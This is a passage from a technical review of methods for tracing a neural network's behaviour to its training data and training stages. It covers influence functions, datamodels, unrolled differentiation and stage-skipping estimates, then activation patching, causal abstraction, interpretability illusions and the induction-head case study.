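The first three sources accounted for most of the mismatch in every neural network tested. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, which already includes them. If $\theta^s$ are the finished weights and $h(\theta,x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, it is the $\theta$ that minimises

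$$\frac1N\sum_i D_i\big(h(\theta,x_i),h(\theta^s,x_i)\big)-\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data, using a measure of difference called a Bregman divergence. The second rewards a worse fit to $z$, and the third penalises changes to the weights. The result is a model that fits $z$ less well but otherwise stays as close as possible to the finished model.

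To test this, they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, then removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. The correlations between the influence estimates and the measured changes in test loss were:

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
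| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only twenty removals, the correlations are rough, and the rank correlation between the estimates and the proximal Bregman response was as low as 0.52 for LeNet. Still, the estimates track the proximal Bregman response much better than they track retraining.

Bae and colleagues argue that this is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less useful for tracing where a behaviour came from, because the new quantity describes a change to the finished model. The formula uses only the finished weights, so it also scores texts the model never trained on. The score for such a text is the predicted effect of adding it.

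For the same reason, influence functions cannot separate stages of training. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that trains on one dataset and then on another. Applying the formula to both datasets together assumes that the final weights are optimal for both, but the second stage may have made the model worse on the first.

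Researchers still interpret influence functions in more than one way. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the proximal Bregman interpretation for language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) still measures accuracy against the quantity that interpretation defines. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) instead interprets influence functions as approximating how removing data shifts the whole distribution of models that training might produce, which would bring them closer to estimating a recipe effect.

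### Averaging over many runs

The recipe effect can also come from brute force. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For every test image, they recorded each classifier's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They then fitted a linear model,

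$$\text{margin}\approx\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i\,\mathbf 1[\text{image } i \text{ was in the training set}],$$

with a penalty that pushes most of the coefficients to zero. This is a datamodel. Chance decided which images each classifier trained on, so $\beta_i$ estimates the average effect of including image $i$, over many seeds and many choices of the other images.

To check the datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random halves of the training set, trained 100 classifiers on each and averaged their margins. The correlation between the datamodels' predictions and these averages was above 0.99. They then removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen images from the full training set and retrained. This was a harder test because the datamodels had been fitted only to random halves, but the correlation was still 0.96.

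Each of these classifiers took about 17 seconds to train. The method is out of reach for language-model pretraining.

### Following one run

Unrolled differentiation estimates the effect of an example from the steps of a single training run. Suppose example $z$ appears once, at step $k$, in a batch of $B$ examples. For plain gradient descent with $T$ steps, the slope of the final weights with respect to the importance of $z$ is

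$$\frac{d\theta_T}{dw_z}=-\Big[(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\Big]\frac{\eta_k}{B}\nabla L(z,\theta_k),$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step $j$. The part after the square brackets is the change that $z$ made to the weights at the time. The product in brackets describes what later training did to that change. Unlike the influence function, this formula uses the gradient at step $k$, so an example the model never trained on has no effect.

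With a single weight and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies the change by $1-0.1H$. If the curvature $H$ is 2, the factor is 0.8, and after 20 steps only about 1% of the change is left. If the curvature is −1, which is possible for a non-convex loss, the factor is 1.1, and after 20 steps the change is almost seven times as large.

The exact calculation needs the weights from every step, which can take an enormous amount of storage. Bae and colleagues proposed an approximation, SOURCE, in 2024. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as statistically constant within each. In their experiments it needed six checkpoints and predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods. SOURCE can separate the effects of different stages, but because it averages within each segment, it misses the effect of an example's exact position in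 that segment.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates the exact slope for one training run. It works backwards from the final model, recomputing earlier states as needed instead of storing them all. This takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it has to be repeated for every test example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that the same slopes can then be used to predict the effect of removing any set of training examples.

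The usual check for such methods is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers pick many random subsets of the training data, retrain on each, and measure the loss on a test example. They also predict each result by adding up the estimated effects of the examples in the subset. The score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured losses. Bae and colleagues retrained on each subset with between 5 and 100 seeds and averaged the results, which tests predictions of the recipe effect. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the seed fixed, which tests predictions of the run effect.

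When a random 1% of the data was removed, MAGIC achieved a rank correlation of 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method. For Gemma-2B, a small Google language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC achieved 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. Part of the gap arises because existing methods aim to estimate average effects and cannot predict the peculiarities of one run. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes nearly correctly, which rank correlation does not measure.

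### When training examples are redundant

MAGIC's score falls when 20% of the data is missing, although its slopes are exact. The straight line drawn from those slopes becomes less accurate further from the full training set. Overdetermination can cause this inaccuracy.

Suppose a model learns a fact if it trains on either of two texts. With importances $w_1$ and $w_2$, let its performance be

$$f=1-(1-w_1)(1-w_2).$$

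With both texts in the data, both slopes are zero, so a linear estimate predicts that removing both texts changes nothing. In fact, performance falls from 1 to 0. A datamodel fitted to random halves of the data would give each text a coefficient of 0.5, because each text matters only when the other is missing, which is half the time. It would correctly predict a fall of 1 if both were removed, but it would also predict a fall of 0.5 if only one were removed, which would actually change nothing.

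Neither set of estimates is right for every removal, even in this tiny case. Similarly, Ilyas and colleagues found with real images that the best subset size for fitting datamodels depended on the kind of removal being predicted.

### Skipping a whole stage

In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang and colleagues estimate the result of the imagined run that skips one stage. They start with a single step $t$. Without it, the weights after the step would have been the same as before it, so the immediate effect is known exactly:

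$$\delta_{t+1}=\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t .$$

To carry this difference forward, they multiply it by the same kind of factor as in unrolled differentiation. For plain gradient descent,

$$\delta_{k+1}\approx(I-\eta_kH_k)\,\delta_k .$$

At the end of training, the product of $\delta_K$ and the gradient of the model's performance gives the estimated effect of step $t$. The full version of the method also tracks momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into later ones, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Adding up the estimated effects of a stage's steps gives the estimated effect of the stage.

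Summing the effects of individual steps only approximates the effect of a whole stage, even when each step's effect is exact. For example, suppose a model has one weight that starts at 0 and a loss of $(\theta-1)^2/2$. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step moves the weight to 0.5 and the second to 0.75. Skipping either step alone leaves it at 0.5, so each step has an effect of 0.25 and the sum is 0.5. But skipping both leaves the weight at 0, so the true effect of the two-step stage is 0.75. The sum is too small because the second step moves the weight further when the first is skipped, which partly makes up for the missing step.

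Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with models that they retrained without the stage. On MNIST, the correlation averaged about 0.95 over five tests, which included an inserted example, mislabelled data and rotated digits. They also trained models in three stages on harder tasks, with different data in each stage:

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising blond hair in photographs (CelebA) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
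| Detecting toxic comments (CivilComments) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reading chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

These are correlations across test examples. They show how well the method predicts which examples a stage helped or harmed most, but estimates that were all ten times too small would give the same correlations. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the retrained models restarted momentum and the learning-rate schedule for the stages after the skipped one.

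In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the estimates could guide a change to training. Models trained on CelebA tend to use gender as a clue to hair colour. The researchers divided a training run into ten stages and estimated how much each had contributed to predicting gender. Retraining without the two stages that had contributed most lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.11, while skipping only the stage with the most negative effect raised it by 0.09.

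### Why early stages are hardest to attribute

Zhang and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the error of their estimate. The error is the distance between the estimated and the true effect of the stage. Under certain smoothness and stability assumptions,

$$\text{error}\le\tfrac12\,C\,D^2\,e^{2\eta\Lambda R}.$$

$D$ is the sum of the sizes of the immediate changes that the steps of the stage made. The constant $C$ depends on how fast the curvature of the loss changes and how sharply performance responds to the weights. $\eta$ is the largest learning rate, $\Lambda$ measures how unstable training is, and $R$ is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training.

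Suppose $\eta\Lambda$ is 0.001, so that one step can enlarge a difference between two runs by about 0.1%. The exponential factor is then about 7 for a stage that begins 1,000 steps before the end, and about 22,000 for one that begins 5,000 steps before the end.

The method measures the curvature $H_k$ only along the run that took place. If skipping a stage changes the later weights slightly, the curvature there will be nearly the same and the estimate will be good. But small differences can grow at each step, and after enough steps the run without that stage may reach a region where the curvature is quite different, making the estimate less accurate. This is more likely for an early stage because more steps follow it.

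The limit describes the worst case, so actual errors need not follow it. On CelebA, the estimates get more accurate with each stage, as the formula suggests, but on the X-rays the last stage has the lowest correlation. No training follows the last stage, so the error there must come from within the stage, perhaps because it changed the weights a lot or because the model learned some of the same things in different steps.

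The start of training is a problem for MAGIC too. Its predictions are reliable only if small changes in the importances have a smooth effect, which they often do not in ordinary training. Ilyas and Engstrom found they could make the effect smooth by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the initial weights, but then the method cannot attribute anything to those steps.

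These estimates are even harder to make for large language models. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on small and medium-sized models and leave open whether it scales to larger ones. It also needs a record of the training run. In another test, they hid poisoned images in the training data. The method could identify the poisoned batches when the images were concentrated in a few batches, but did less well when every batch contained some. It would have the same problem with a habit whose causes are scattered throughout pretraining.

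### Texts that state a fact and texts that influence its prediction

A natural way to look for what caused a language model to be able to complete "Carleton College is located in the following country" is to search its training data for texts that say where the college is. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such texts are the ones that most influence the prediction. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 365 million web passages and tested it on 5,415 facts.

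For each fact, they retrieved ten passages in several ways. One was BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. Their own method, TrackStar, compares the gradients of the loss on the fact and on each passage, after corrections that play a role similar to $H^{-1}$ in the influence function. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

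| | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a supporting passage among the ten retrieved | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) | 0.83 | 2.11 |

BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice as much effect on the model. In a separate test on sentences from Wikipedia, sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90 points.

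Some of the influential passages supported the answer indirectly. For a question about the native language of the Dutch writer Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam. For the claim that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California with a similar name. Chang and colleagues suggest that when a model lacks information about a person, its answer may be based on associations, such as those between names and nationalities. Other passages seemed to be noise, such as the podcast advertisement that ranked first for the claim that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

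The test measures what a passage would do to the finished model, which may differ from what it did during training. If the model had already learned a fact thoroughly from texts that state it, one more such text would change little, even though those texts were the cause. Chang and colleagues mention this saturation as a possible reason TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts. The test also favored TrackStar, because comparing gradients at the finished weights is close to predicting the result of one more training step.

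The two kinds of text overlapped more in larger models and later in training. But even in the largest model, many of the most influential passages did not state the fact.

The datamodel experiments on images provide evidence from actual retraining. The training images with the largest coefficients usually looked like the test image, so resemblance is a useful clue to influence. But resemblance was a poor guide when Ilyas and colleagues searched for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make classifiers get a test image wrong. Using datamodels, they found sets of fewer than 40 images for a fifth of the test images. They also tried three other rankings, including one by similarity in a pretrained network's internal representation, and the best of these required removing more than 600 images to get the same share of test images wrong.

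## Interventions on the finished model

Researchers can change one of a trained model's internal values and rerun the model as often as they like, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train another. These experiments show which parts of the model produce a behaviour now, but not which part of training, if any, put those parts there.

Finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the model's internal activity. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to working out a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right instruments could do it, but the pond makes no use of the word. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have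 to change it and see whether the model's behavior changes.

### Ablation and activation patching on one prompt

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and a researcher wants to know whether a certain attention head contributes. To ablate the head, she would:

1. run the model on the prompt and record how strongly it favours "Paris";
2. run it again with the head's output replaced by a fixed value, such as zero or the head's average over many texts;
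3. compare the two results.

If the preference for "Paris" drops, the head contributes something, but it might be information about France or something that any sentence needs.

Activation patching is more specific, because it replaces the head's value with the one it has on another prompt. Here the researcher would:

1. run the model on the France prompt and save its internal values;
2. run it on "The capital of Germany is", which it completes with "Berlin";
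3. run the Germany prompt again, but with the head's output replaced by the value saved from the France prompt.

If the model now answers "Paris", the head carries information that distinguishes the two countries. Anything the head does identically for both prompts stays the same.

Most patches shift the answer only partway, so researchers usually measure the effect in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In an invented example, the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Berlin" is 4 on the France prompt and −4 on the Germany prompt. If patching the head into the Germany run raises the difference to 2, the patch has closed 6 points of the 8-point gap, or 75%.

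Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of such methods, treat both ablation and patching as ways to measure an indirect effect. Let $x$ be the prompt, $m$ the measurement, $z$ the normal value of a part $Z$, and $z'$ its replacement. The indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE}=m(Z=z\mid X=x)-m(do(Z=z')\mid X=x).$$

In the example, this is $-4-2=-6$, which is negative because the patch raised the measurement. The result depends on $z'$. Using zeros, averages, random noise or values from another prompt can make different parts of the same model appear important.

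### Which variables to look at

Within a single pass through a neural network, earlier layers feed later ones and nothing flows back, so the direction of causation between two internal values is already known. Researchers can also read and set every value exactly, so there are no hidden common causes. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) accept that in one sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. But a person can't tell from billions of weights how the model arrives at an answer such as "Paris". Researchers still have to work out which groups of values to treat as single variables, and what those variables stand for.

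A higher-level description can even lose the clear causal direction of the low-level one. Geiger and colleagues give the example of bubble sort, which sorts a list by passing through it repeatedly and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. If each position in the list has a separate variable for each pass, the causal graph has no loops. If we merge each position's variables into one, the graph has loops because the positions influence each other.

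### Aligning a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. Here the complicated model is the network, and the simple one is an algorithm that a person can understand. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons and a rule for translating their values into a value of the variable, though some neurons may be left over. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the neurons and translating the result always gives the same answer as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

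Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm computes $Y_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $Y_2$, whether the second does, then checks whether they are equal. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm, aligning four neurons of its first hidden layer with $Y_1$ and the other four with $Y_2$.

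They tested the alignment with interchange interventions. The network processes a base input while the neurons for one variable take the values they have on a different, source input:

| | First pair | Second pair | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | true | false | false |
| Source input | square, pentagon | triangle, triangle | false | true | false |
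| Base input with $Y_2$ from the source | | | true | true | true |

Each input gives "false" on its own, but the algorithm predicts "true" for the combination, and so does the network. A network that had memorised the answers to all 81 possible inputs would be right every time without the patch, but we would have no reason to expect it to pass this test. Geiger and colleagues checked their network on every combination of base and source inputs, and its output always matched the algorithm's.

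The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of these interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. At 100%, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network on the interventions tested. For large models, researchers usually hope for an approximate abstraction.

Trained networks rarely set aside particular neurons for each variable, so distributed alignment search looks for directions in a layer's activity instead. It uses gradient descent to find a rotation of that activity that makes some of the new axes behave like the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues report that this worked for a network trained on the shapes task, although the algorithm was not visible in the network's weights.

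### Present use and origin

A successful intervention shows that a model uses a part now. Suppose ablating a head that carries drug names lowers the fine-tuned medical model's exam score. Fine-tuning may have created this head, or the head may have done the same job since pretraining. Researchers could check by repeating the ablation on the checkpoint from before fine-tuning. If the head did nothing there, fine-tuning gave it its role, but fine-tuning on an unrelated subject such as gardening might have done the same.

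An ablation that has no effect reveals just as little about why the part formed, because the part may have mattered only early in training, as class-selective neurons seem to have done.

### Values the network never produces

An ablation can do damage just by giving later layers a value they have never received. In the earlier example, a vestigial head adds 3 and a later component subtracts 3. Setting the head's output to zero gives the layers after that component a value 3 lower than usual. Replacing the output with its average, 3, would avoid this.

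Patching from another prompt gives a head only values that it actually takes, but the combination of those values with those of the other heads may be one that no text would produce. Millière and Buckner therefore require that the change in behaviour fit the hypothesis and not be explainable as a mere disturbance. They describe an experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas on models trained on stories about emptying beakers of liquid. The experimenters combined a model's internal representations of two stories, each of which emptied a different beaker. The model then continued as if both beakers were empty more often than after either story alone, though not always. The same intervention failed on a similar network with random weights.

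The result is informative even though no text had produced that combination, because the model changed in a specific way that the hypothesis predicted. A general drop in performance would be much weaker evidence, since almost any disturbance can cause one.

### Self-repair

When researchers ablate one component of a model, other components sometimes compensate, so an important component can look unimportant. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite a finding by McGrath and colleagues that some later components of large language models are normally dormant but become active when an earlier component is ablated.

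Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. When a researcher disables it, a later head that normally adds nothing adds 2.5. The logit falls by only 0.5, so the researcher concludes that the first head hardly matters.

One remedy for self-repair is to hold the later head at its normal value during the ablation, and the logit then falls by the full 3. Path patching, which Geiger and colleagues analyse as a form of interchange intervention, can hold other parts fixed in this way. The first head does contribute 3 in an ordinary run, and removing it does lower the logit by only 0.5 if the later head is free to change. However, holding the later head fixed puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

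### Redundant causes and broken chains

In self-repair, the backup becomes active only after the ablation, whereas in overdetermination several sufficient causes are active all along. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that overdetermination systematically lowers the recall (the share of real causes found) of methods based on counterfactual interventions. The missed causes are the ones with duplicates, so they are not a random sample.

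How much a researcher misses depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose two heads carry the information that the country is France. The table shows what happens if either head is enough for the model to answer "Paris", and if both are necessary:

| Experiment | Either head is enough | Both heads are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one head's value in the France run | No change | "Paris" is lost |
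| Copy one head's value from the France run into the Germany run | "Paris" appears | No change |

Each experiment finds heads that the other misses, so it is worth doing both. But if there are three heads and any two are enough, neither experiment finds any of them. The researcher would then have to patch heads in pairs, and a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs.

The same work points out that if $A$ affects $B$ and $B$ affects $C$, it doesn't follow that $A$ affects $C$. Suppose a head raises an internal value from 3 to 5, and the model answers "yes" whenever that value is above 0. Disabling the head lowers the value to 3, and setting the value to 0 changes the answer. But disabling the head doesn't change the answer, because 3 is still above 0.

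This matters for methods that build a circuit (a subnetwork responsible for some behaviour) one link at a time. According to Mueller and colleagues, ACDC, an automated method, first finds components that strongly affect the output, then components that strongly affect those, and so on. In the invented case, ACDC could include a head that makes no difference to the answer. Testing each component directly against the output would exclude that head, but it would also exclude components that matter but have a duplicate.

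### Patching a direction the model does not use

Researchers who look for a single direction in a layer's activity face a different risk. To patch a direction, they change only the part of the activity that lies along it. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are a layer's activity on two inputs and $v$ is a vector of length 1, patching from $A$ into $B$ gives

$$h_B+(v^\top h_A-v^\top h_B)\,v .$$

Makelov and colleagues show how this can mislead with a network that copies a number. Its three hidden units are $h_1=x$, $h_2=0$ and $h_3=x$, and its output is $2h_2+h_3$. The input reaches the output through $h_3$ alone, because $h_1$ is not connected to the output and $h_2$ is always zero. Now suppose we patch from an input of 6 into an input of 2, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$:

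| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Input 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Input 2, patched | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

$h_1$ supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the patch moves part of that difference into the dormant unit $h_2$, which can affect the output. The output therefore changes from 2 to 6, which can be mistaken for evidence that the patched direction had stored the input.

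They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had identified attention heads that pass on which position the repeated name came in, and had found no significant contribution from a feed-forward layer nearby. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search to find a direction in that layer that seemed to carry the position. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed:

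| What they patched | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% |
| The direction they had found | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% |
| Only the part that cannot | 0% |

A genuine carrier of the position should keep most of its effect when researchers remove a part of it that can't influence the output. The layer's 3,072 neurons write to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activity have no effect on the output.

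Splitting a direction this way is a practical check for the illusion. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching altogether. They also found a direction in the residual stream (the running total that all the layers read from and add to). Patching along this direction removed 140.7% of the preference, so on average it reversed the preference. Further experiments supported the direction's role in the task.

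They acknowledge that the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial in the number-copying network, because rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction take the role of $h_3$. They argue that the distinction is more meaningful in GPT-2, because such a rotation would have to mix activity from different components.

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), Wu and colleagues replied that explanations found with distributed alignment search still let people predict and control the model. That is a good reply for someone who only wants to steer a model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know where training stored something. Makelov and colleagues show that patching a direction is approximately equivalent to a kind of small weight edit that researchers use to change the facts a model outputs. Such an edit can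 work by activating a dormant pathway, which may explain why Hase and colleagues had earlier found that these edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even when every intervention gives the expected result, a different explanation may fit the results equally well. Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

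Their example network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough that they could list every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each had 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical operations. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 different alignments altogether.

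The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

In the two-variable examples with unknown causal direction, further interventions could separate the rival models. Méloux and colleagues, however, had already tried every circuit in the small network, so more tests of the same kind would not narrow down the explanations. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either. Some of the extra explanations may reflect real redundancy, because a network can compute the same thing in two places, and two descriptions could each be right about their own part.

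Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria. The full theory of causal abstraction, unlike interchange intervention accuracy, requires an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify leaving out any component. Another option is to accept several explanations, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Results from toy networks may not carry over to language models, but Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

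The choice between explanations can change the answer to a question about training. If two circuits both pass every test on the finished model, but one formed at step 1,000 and the other at step 5,000, there is no single answer to when training produced "the" circuit.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

How much an alignment test reveals also depends on how complicated the translation between neurons and variables may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an arbitrarily powerful translation can align any neural network with any algorithm. Passing the test with such a translation therefore provides no information about the network.

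The shapes task roughly illustrates why. If a layer merely copies the four shapes, a sufficiently flexible translation could compare the first two itself and report the result as $Y_1$, even though the network has not compared anything yet. To intervene on $Y_1$, the translation could choose whatever pattern of activity makes the later layers give the required output. The explanation would then attribute to the network a computation that the translation performs.

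Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, such as rotations, which assumes that networks encode their variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this assumption, there is no principled way to decide how complex a translation to allow in exchange for a better fit.

Restricting themselves to linear maps has sometimes led researchers to better variables. Millière and Buckner describe Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello. The researchers who first studied it could reliably decode the board state with non-linear probes, and concluded that the model represented it non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then found that linear probes worked well if they classified each square as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white. Adding a vector to the model's activity to change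 a square's owner changed which moves the model predicted.

But linear maps may also miss information that a network stores. Geiger and colleagues cite simple recurrent networks that store information in "onion" representations, which no linear map can access. A researcher who needs a more flexible map could at least test it on an untrained copy of the network. If it fits the untrained copy equally well, the fit is not evidence of anything training produced.

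### What makes a good explanation

Despite these limits, Millière and Buckner argue that interventions are a better route to understanding neural networks than behavioural tests or probes alone. Good answers on a benchmark could come from memorised text, and a probe can detect information that the model does not use. An intervention can show that a hypothesis about the model's internal causes is false. Researchers also have much more control over artificial networks than neuroscientists have over brains. Millière and Buckner concede that the methods usually require full access to the weights, often take a lot of computation, and can produce misleading results.

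Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing the unit of analysis, such as a neuron, a head or a direction, to suit the purpose. They propose four general criteria for an explanation:

- Faithfulness: it matches what the original model does.
- Sparsity: it uses as little of the model as possible.
- Generality: it holds for a wide range of inputs.
- Selectivity: it covers the behaviour in question and as little else as possible.

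Faithfulness and sparsity conflict as criteria for an explanation of a network, since the whole network is a perfectly faithful explanation of itself but not a sparse one. Mueller and colleagues say that researchers commonly measure faithfulness and increasingly measure sparsity, but rarely test generality and mostly assume selectivity without checking it.

One reason to test generality is that an experiment may not separate two possible causes. Mueller and colleagues mention a model that might refuse a request either because it represents the request as toxic or because the request mentions a particular demographic group. If every toxic example also mentions such a group, patching between toxic and harmless requests can't show which one caused the refusal. The experimenter would also need toxic requests that mention no group and harmless ones that do.

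*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms. The risks it identifies in relying on mechanistic explanations for safety include false confidence when an explanation is partial or mistaken.

### Tracing a known mechanism back through training

Once researchers understand a mechanism in a finished model, they can measure it at earlier checkpoints. Millière and Buckner describe how Nanda, Chan and colleagues did this for small models trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (9 plus 5 is 2). The models first memorised the training examples and only much later learned to answer new ones, a pattern called grokking.

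The researchers worked out that a trained model turns each number into a rotation and combines the two rotations. It then checks each possible answer $c$ by rotating back by $c$. In simplified form, for numbers $a$ and $b$ and modulus $P$, the score for $c$ is

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{P}\right),$$

where $k$ is a whole number that sets the size of the rotations. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct answer, because the rotations then cancel.

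Knowing this, they could track how far the mechanism had developed at each stage of training. It grew gradually for some time while accuracy on new examples stayed low. In a final phase, the memorised answers faded and accuracy jumped. An observer judging by accuracy alone would have dated the start of the mechanism much too late.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the loss of the memorised answers to weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero throughout training. Testing that claim requires training runs with different amounts of weight decay, and can't be done by patching the finished model.

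## How the kinds of evidence combine in the case of induction heads

Researchers have applied almost every method described so far to the claim that language models learn from their prompts because induction heads form during training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size.

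### The mechanism and the two meanings of in-context learning

Suppose a model has just read A B C A B, where each letter stands for any token. An induction head makes C the more likely next token, with help from a head in an earlier layer:

1. At every position, the earlier head copies information from the token just before. The C in third place now carries the information that it follows a B.
2. At the final B, the induction head looks for an earlier position that follows a B, and finds the C.
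3. It copies what it found there, which raises the logit of C.

This works even if the model never saw these tokens together in training. It normally takes two layers, because the C carries no information about its neighbour until the earlier head adds it.

"In-context learning" has two meanings in this debate. Olsson and colleagues mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and they measure the difference in loss:

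$$\text{score}=L_{50}-L_{500},$$

where $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens. Others mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, such as completing "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" with "Lima". An induction head could obviously help with repeated text, but "Lima" appears nowhere in the prompt.

### Heads and score rise together

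Olsson and colleagues examined checkpoints of 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the in-context learning score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. At 0.4, the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads appeared in the same period. Models with only one layer never formed them, and their scores stayed low.

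The model's predictions also changed in the way copying would produce. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had appeared earlier. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

A shared cause could still explain both changes. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned at this point to combine heads from different layers, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that use context. The timing is also imprecise in the larger models, which had only about 15 checkpoints, each after twice as many steps as the one before. The models are also not fully independent evidence, because all those trained on a given dataset read the same texts in the same order, and a peculiar stretch of data could have affected them all. This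 explanation is unlikely, however, because small models trained only on books showed the same pattern.

### An architecture that makes the heads easier to form

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An attention head chooses where to look by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. In the altered models, each key also contains some of the key before it:

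$$k'_j=s\,k_j+(1-s)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $s$ between 0 and 1 for each head. In A B C A B, the key at C can now include information about B, so an induction head no longer needs help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change formed induction heads and showed the jump in the score. In two-layer models, both came earlier than usual.

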